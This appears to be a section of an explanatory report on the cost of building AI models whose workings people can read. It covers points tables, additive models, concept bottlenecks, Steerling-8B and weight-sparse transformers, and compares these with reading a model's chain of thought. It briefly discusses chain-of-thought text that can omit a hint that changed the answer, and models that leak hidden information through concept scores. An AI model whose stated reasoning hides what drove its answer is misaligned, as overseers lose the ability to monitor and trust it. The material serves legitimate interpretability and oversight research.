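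Redwood Research wants companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their leading models and outside evaluators to check the figures. Those figures would show how much unreadable reasoning each design allows, but not how much the design improves the model's scores. Measuring the improvement would require a company to train the same large model with and without latent reasoning and publish both results.

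## What does it cost to build a model whose internal workings can be read?

Readers can learn less from a model's text when the model writes less. Developers could instead build a model whose internal calculations people can follow. MYCIN was one such system, and some modern designs also aim to be followed this way but learn from data.

### Predictions that a reader can add up

The simplest of these designs make predictions from tables, where each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm learned from criminal records. It estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

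| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The published risks follow this formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, for a risk of 88%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, for a risk of 50%. The same sum gives the prediction and explains it. A judge can also see what the model leaves out, such as how serious the latest charge is.

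A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + ...

Each curve shows how one fact raises or lowers the score. Some versions add terms for pairs of facts, which a reader can view as contour maps. Researchers call these glass-box models, in contrast to black boxes, whose workings people can't follow.

### Is the trade-off with accuracy a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. The argument mainly concerns data tables whose columns are already meaningful. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well. The larger this group of good models, the more likely it is to include one that people can read.

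Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. An algorithm found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn. Rudin's stronger evidence is other research on rearrest, in which learning methods that produce readable models were about as accurate as standard ones.

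Readable models can even end up more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with them. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Gorry had hoped for the same kind of improvement from expert systems.

In Rudin's account, the main costs are expert time and computing. To find a short list of rules, an algorithm can minimise:

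share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list can be extremely slow, although the Broward County list took less than a minute.

Newer comparisons partly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) scored several methods on seven datasets, using a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, beat both of the simple readable methods, logistic regression and a single decision tree, on every dataset. It led the better of the two by 0.015 to 0.042 on five datasets, and by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The XNNTab model, a neural network designed to be readable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets.

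In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with interaction terms on a large benchmark. It ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. They also found that its additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training data. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that the loss from choosing an additive model over a neural network was often modest, and that additive models were most competitive on smaller datasets.

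So accuracy and readability conflict only sometimes on tabular data, and a builder has to try both kinds of model to find out. Some glass-box models are also hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that the contour maps from popular methods can be too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike's models, which use simpler shapes, matched standard additive models without pair terms on six datasets and came close to those with pair terms.

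### Why images and language are harder

A column such as "prior arrests" means much the same in every row, but a single pixel means almost nothing on its own, because a bird can appear anywhere in a picture. The meaning of a word also depends on its neighbours. An additive model might learn that "not" and "bad" both suggest a negative review, and therefore misclassify "not bad". Adding a term for the pair would fix this error, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and many meanings depend on whole sentences.

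*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when a result depends on combinations of many facts. It also notes that boosted decision trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data. A readable model that performs as well as a neural network on tabular data has therefore matched it where neural networks have no special advantage.

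Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images, but thinks image models can still be readable without losing accuracy. One example is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. However, the network learns its measure of similarity, so a reader can see which two heads it matched but not what made them similar.

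### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a similar compromise. One part predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). To identify a bird, the first part might output "hooked beak: yes" and "yellow legs: no". If the second part is a weighted sum, a person can read it like the points table.

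The loss of accuracy depends on the list of concepts. Suppose 100 birds include 10 from each of two species that differ only in leg colour. If the list leaves out leg colour, even perfect recognition of the other concepts can't separate the two species, and the model will get at most 90 birds right on average. A longer list raises that limit, but someone has to label the extra concepts and users have more to read. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of concepts limits how far any redesign can improve the trade-off.

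In practice, a model can get around the limit by leaking extra information through its concept scores. It usually reports each concept as a number, so it could score "hooked beak" as 0.81 for birds with one kind of leg and 0.83 for birds with another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it classify a person as male. Restricting each concept to yes or no removes the decimal places that can carry this extra information.

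Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model with enough concepts can probably separate the classes even if the concepts are random, so good accuracy isn't evidence that the named concepts produced the answers. Measures of leakage can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a lower leakage score than the standard design (0.002 versus 0.052) only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

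### A language model with 33,000 concepts

The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it scores each possible word:

word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned on its own. The remainder carries whatever the concepts fail to capture. Without it, everything would pass through the concepts, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. On average, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score.

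Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap can't be attributed entirely to its readable design, because training with less compute would lower any model's score.

Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concepts. It concluded that readability makes a model perform slightly worse, by a fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The evidence is uncertain because the parts added for the concepts made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models with concepts at an unusual disadvantage, so larger ones would have caught up somewhat for this reason alone. That could hide a loss in performance that grows with scale.

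The explanation is also faithful only to the last step. An ordinary transformer determines which concepts are active, and the word score doesn't show how.

### Setting most connections to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. A language model's weights are numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron may help with many unrelated tasks. The researchers trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one idea across many other neurons.

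To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still gave the correct option a probability of about 86% when they froze everything else at its average value. They counted circuits with fewer connections as more readable. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

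The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Davis wanted explanations to reveal this kind of fault.

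If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, so developers can in principle recover the lost capability this way. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

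The larger obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 chip is about 16 times faster at multiplying solid blocks of numbers than at other arithmetic, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones. They hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and look for the same circuits in stronger models.

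### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Later designs save computing by limiting something other than the weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) let only a few of a model's internal features be active at a time. They estimate that a version with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much computing to train as an equally capable dense model. It needed 20 billion tokens of text to match the dense model's performance after 3 billion.

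In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. Another model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. It had only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

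Starting from an already trained model may reduce performance even less. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports removing all but about 0.4% of the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters without making them worse at predicting text. The rest of the network remains as dense as before.

### Small circuits can be unfaithful

A sparse model's weights fully describe its calculation, but people read only the small circuit that researchers extract from them. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the extraction method on a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The extracted circuit was right more than 95% of the time with only about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task. The method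 could therefore produce a small circuit for a task the model was unlikely to have learned.

Some parts also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun when two people in a sentence had the same gender, while many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training. The criticism may apply less to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the unused parts to zero rather than to their average values. This gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit ruined the model's performance on the task, but they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful.

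Most nonzero weights in a sparse model remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% and 10% of the sampled weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

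### Readable mechanisms or readable text?

These designs differ from a chain of thought in both price and the kind of faithfulness they provide:

| Design | Reported cost | What the explanation is faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-box model for tables | Often little accuracy, sometimes a lot | The whole calculation |
| Steerling-8B | Up to about 10% of its score, partly because of less training | The step from concepts to words |
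| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | The whole calculation in principle, but extracted circuits need testing |
| Reasoning text trained to be checkable | About half the gain from training in one experiment, almost none with a separate translator | Nothing guaranteed |

Getting readable text from a capable language model takes far fewer resources than building a model with readable circuits, and the text covers far more. A chain of thought can describe a plan with 50 steps, while the 12-part circuit explains the choice of one quotation mark. But the text can omit a hint that changed the answer, whereas a complete and faithful circuit would include it, because the hint can affect the answer only through the model's internal calculations. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes reading the chain of thought as useful now but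 brittle, and reading circuits as more complete but much further from explaining complex behaviour.

A fully readable mechanism can still lack a justification, as MYCIN's rules did. The points table shows how many points being under 25 adds to a prisoner's score, but not why younger people are arrested more often.
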